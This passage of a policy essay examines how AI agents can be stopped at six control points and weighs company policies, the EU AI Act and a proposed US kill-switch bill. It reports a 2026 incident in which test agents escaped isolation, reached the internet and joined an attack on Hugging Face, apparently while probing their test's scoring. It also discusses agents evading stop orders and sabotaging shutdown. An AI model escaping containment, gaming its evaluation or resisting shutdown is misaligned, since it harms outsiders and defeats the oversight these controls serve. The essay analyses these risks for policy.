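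Perez also points out that a language model only produces text, and an ordinary program has to carry out its instructions. An operator can stop that program by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. This is reassuring if the agent can't change these controls.

Stopping the whole system may still be difficult. A stock trade has to pass through an exchange, whereas Perez identifies six places where someone could stop an AI agent and finds a gap in each.

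| Where the stop is | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions already sent may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent's program may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud provider | Someone or something may restart the program elsewhere |
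| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The agent's program keeps running |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Current export rules govern sales of chips, not their use |
| The power supply | A utility or data center | Logs may be lost, and messages and payments already sent remain |

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how this can slow an investigation. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They reached the internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. The Shanghai exchange had traced Everbright's orders in about a minute, because every order came from a known member.

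Perez cites the incident as evidence that strategic resistance now occurs outside the laboratory. But outside investigators found that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test scored them. Escaping from a test is also different from refusing an order to stop, so the incident is better evidence of weak containment than of self-preservation.

The attack also harmed a company that hadn't deployed the agents. Knight's owners paid for most of its accident, which gave them and other firms a strong reason to be careful. If AI accidents mostly harm outsiders, developers will have less reason to pay for good controls unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm.

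Enforcement is also weaker for AI agents. Regulators could fine Knight, Goldman and Merrill for breaking a rule that already applied to them. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they classified about 80% as cases where nobody had stopped the system. That figure doesn't measure how often an available stop failed, because in many cases nobody had the authority or the technical means to attempt one.

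AI agents may be easier to stop than trading programs because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off every customer at once. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension blocked the users named in the order but also many others, just as a trading kill switch can cancel a firm's hedges along with its mistaken orders.

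### Buyers and company policies

Some buyers will pay for control. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios reported that MuleSoft told customers a stop order would hold "even if the agent tries to evade it". Whether or not this claim is true, MuleSoft evidently expects control to be a selling point.

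Buyers of trading services didn't consistently favor safeguards. Retail brokers stopped sending orders to Knight after its accident, but many fast trading firms had chosen brokers that didn't check their orders. A buyer is more likely to want a stop if it would bear the losses from an accident. A hospital that uses an AI agent might insist on one, while a small company with little to lose might prefer the fastest agent.

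Some developers are also making promises about control. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has said the company will build subordinate and controllable systems, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to make sure a system's overseers understand when and how to interrupt it. But as Perez points out, it doesn't require developers to build the means of interrupting it. A model that always stops when told to may complete fewer tasks than one that carries on, so it may need buyers who value control.

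After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its alarm procedure. If a monitor reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight's staff had no such rule and kept looking for the fault while the router traded. Thirty minutes would still be too long for a trading firm. If Knight's losses grew evenly, it lost about $307 million in the first 30 minutes. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

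Other policies mostly concern models that aren't yet in use. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for delaying development or release, but none provides for stopping a model that is already running. Anthropic's framework describes three scenarios for what its competitors are doing and commits Anthropic to delay as needed in only two. This is direct evidence that competition influences how willing a developer is to stop its own work, though not a running agent.

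Competition could also undermine technical safeguards. Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as a second-best option. Developers would put the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past, so that such a system would shut itself down and a weaker one would do its work. But a developer whose system keeps shutting down might strengthen the barrier, and Conitzer fears an arms race over who will take the bigger risk. Merrill Lynch's managers did something similar when they set order limits too high to block anything.

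### Laws on stopping AI

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar. Perez explains that a company using such a system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system is dangerous, but that no public authority can press the button. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

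In the US, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

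The bill counts sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction as a serious incident, even if it harms nobody. The company would have to report it within 15 days. This could help authorities find resistant agents before they spread, if the company notices the sabotage. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It's unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count, since it began in a test and continued outside it.

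Because the bill would apply to every large developer, no covered company would lose customers to another for maintaining a shutdown capability. The SEC's ban on naked access worked in a similar way. But the bill wouldn't cover a firm that developed a model and used it only for its own trades, because the firm wouldn't be offering the model to anyone else. The Secretary could change the definition later.

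The maximum penalty for ignoring a shutdown order would be $20 million a day, more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. But a company earning $100 million a day from its model could pay the penalty and still come out ahead, at least until a court intervened. A penalty based on turnover, like the EU's, would avoid this problem.

Perez notes that the bill doesn't cover servers, chips or power supplies, and doesn't specify the order in which a company should apply the stops. Perez would require companies to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent. Perez would also give authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure and plan for stops that fail. The trading record supports having several stops, since Everbright's limit failed and Knight's staff didn't use the stop they had.

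Congress has not passed the bill. Stanciuc reported in September that senators didn't expect any of the AI bills before them to advance soon (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, and the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, became chair of the House Democratic caucus. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation, but Giella describes AI as one of the few areas on which the two parties might still agree (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).
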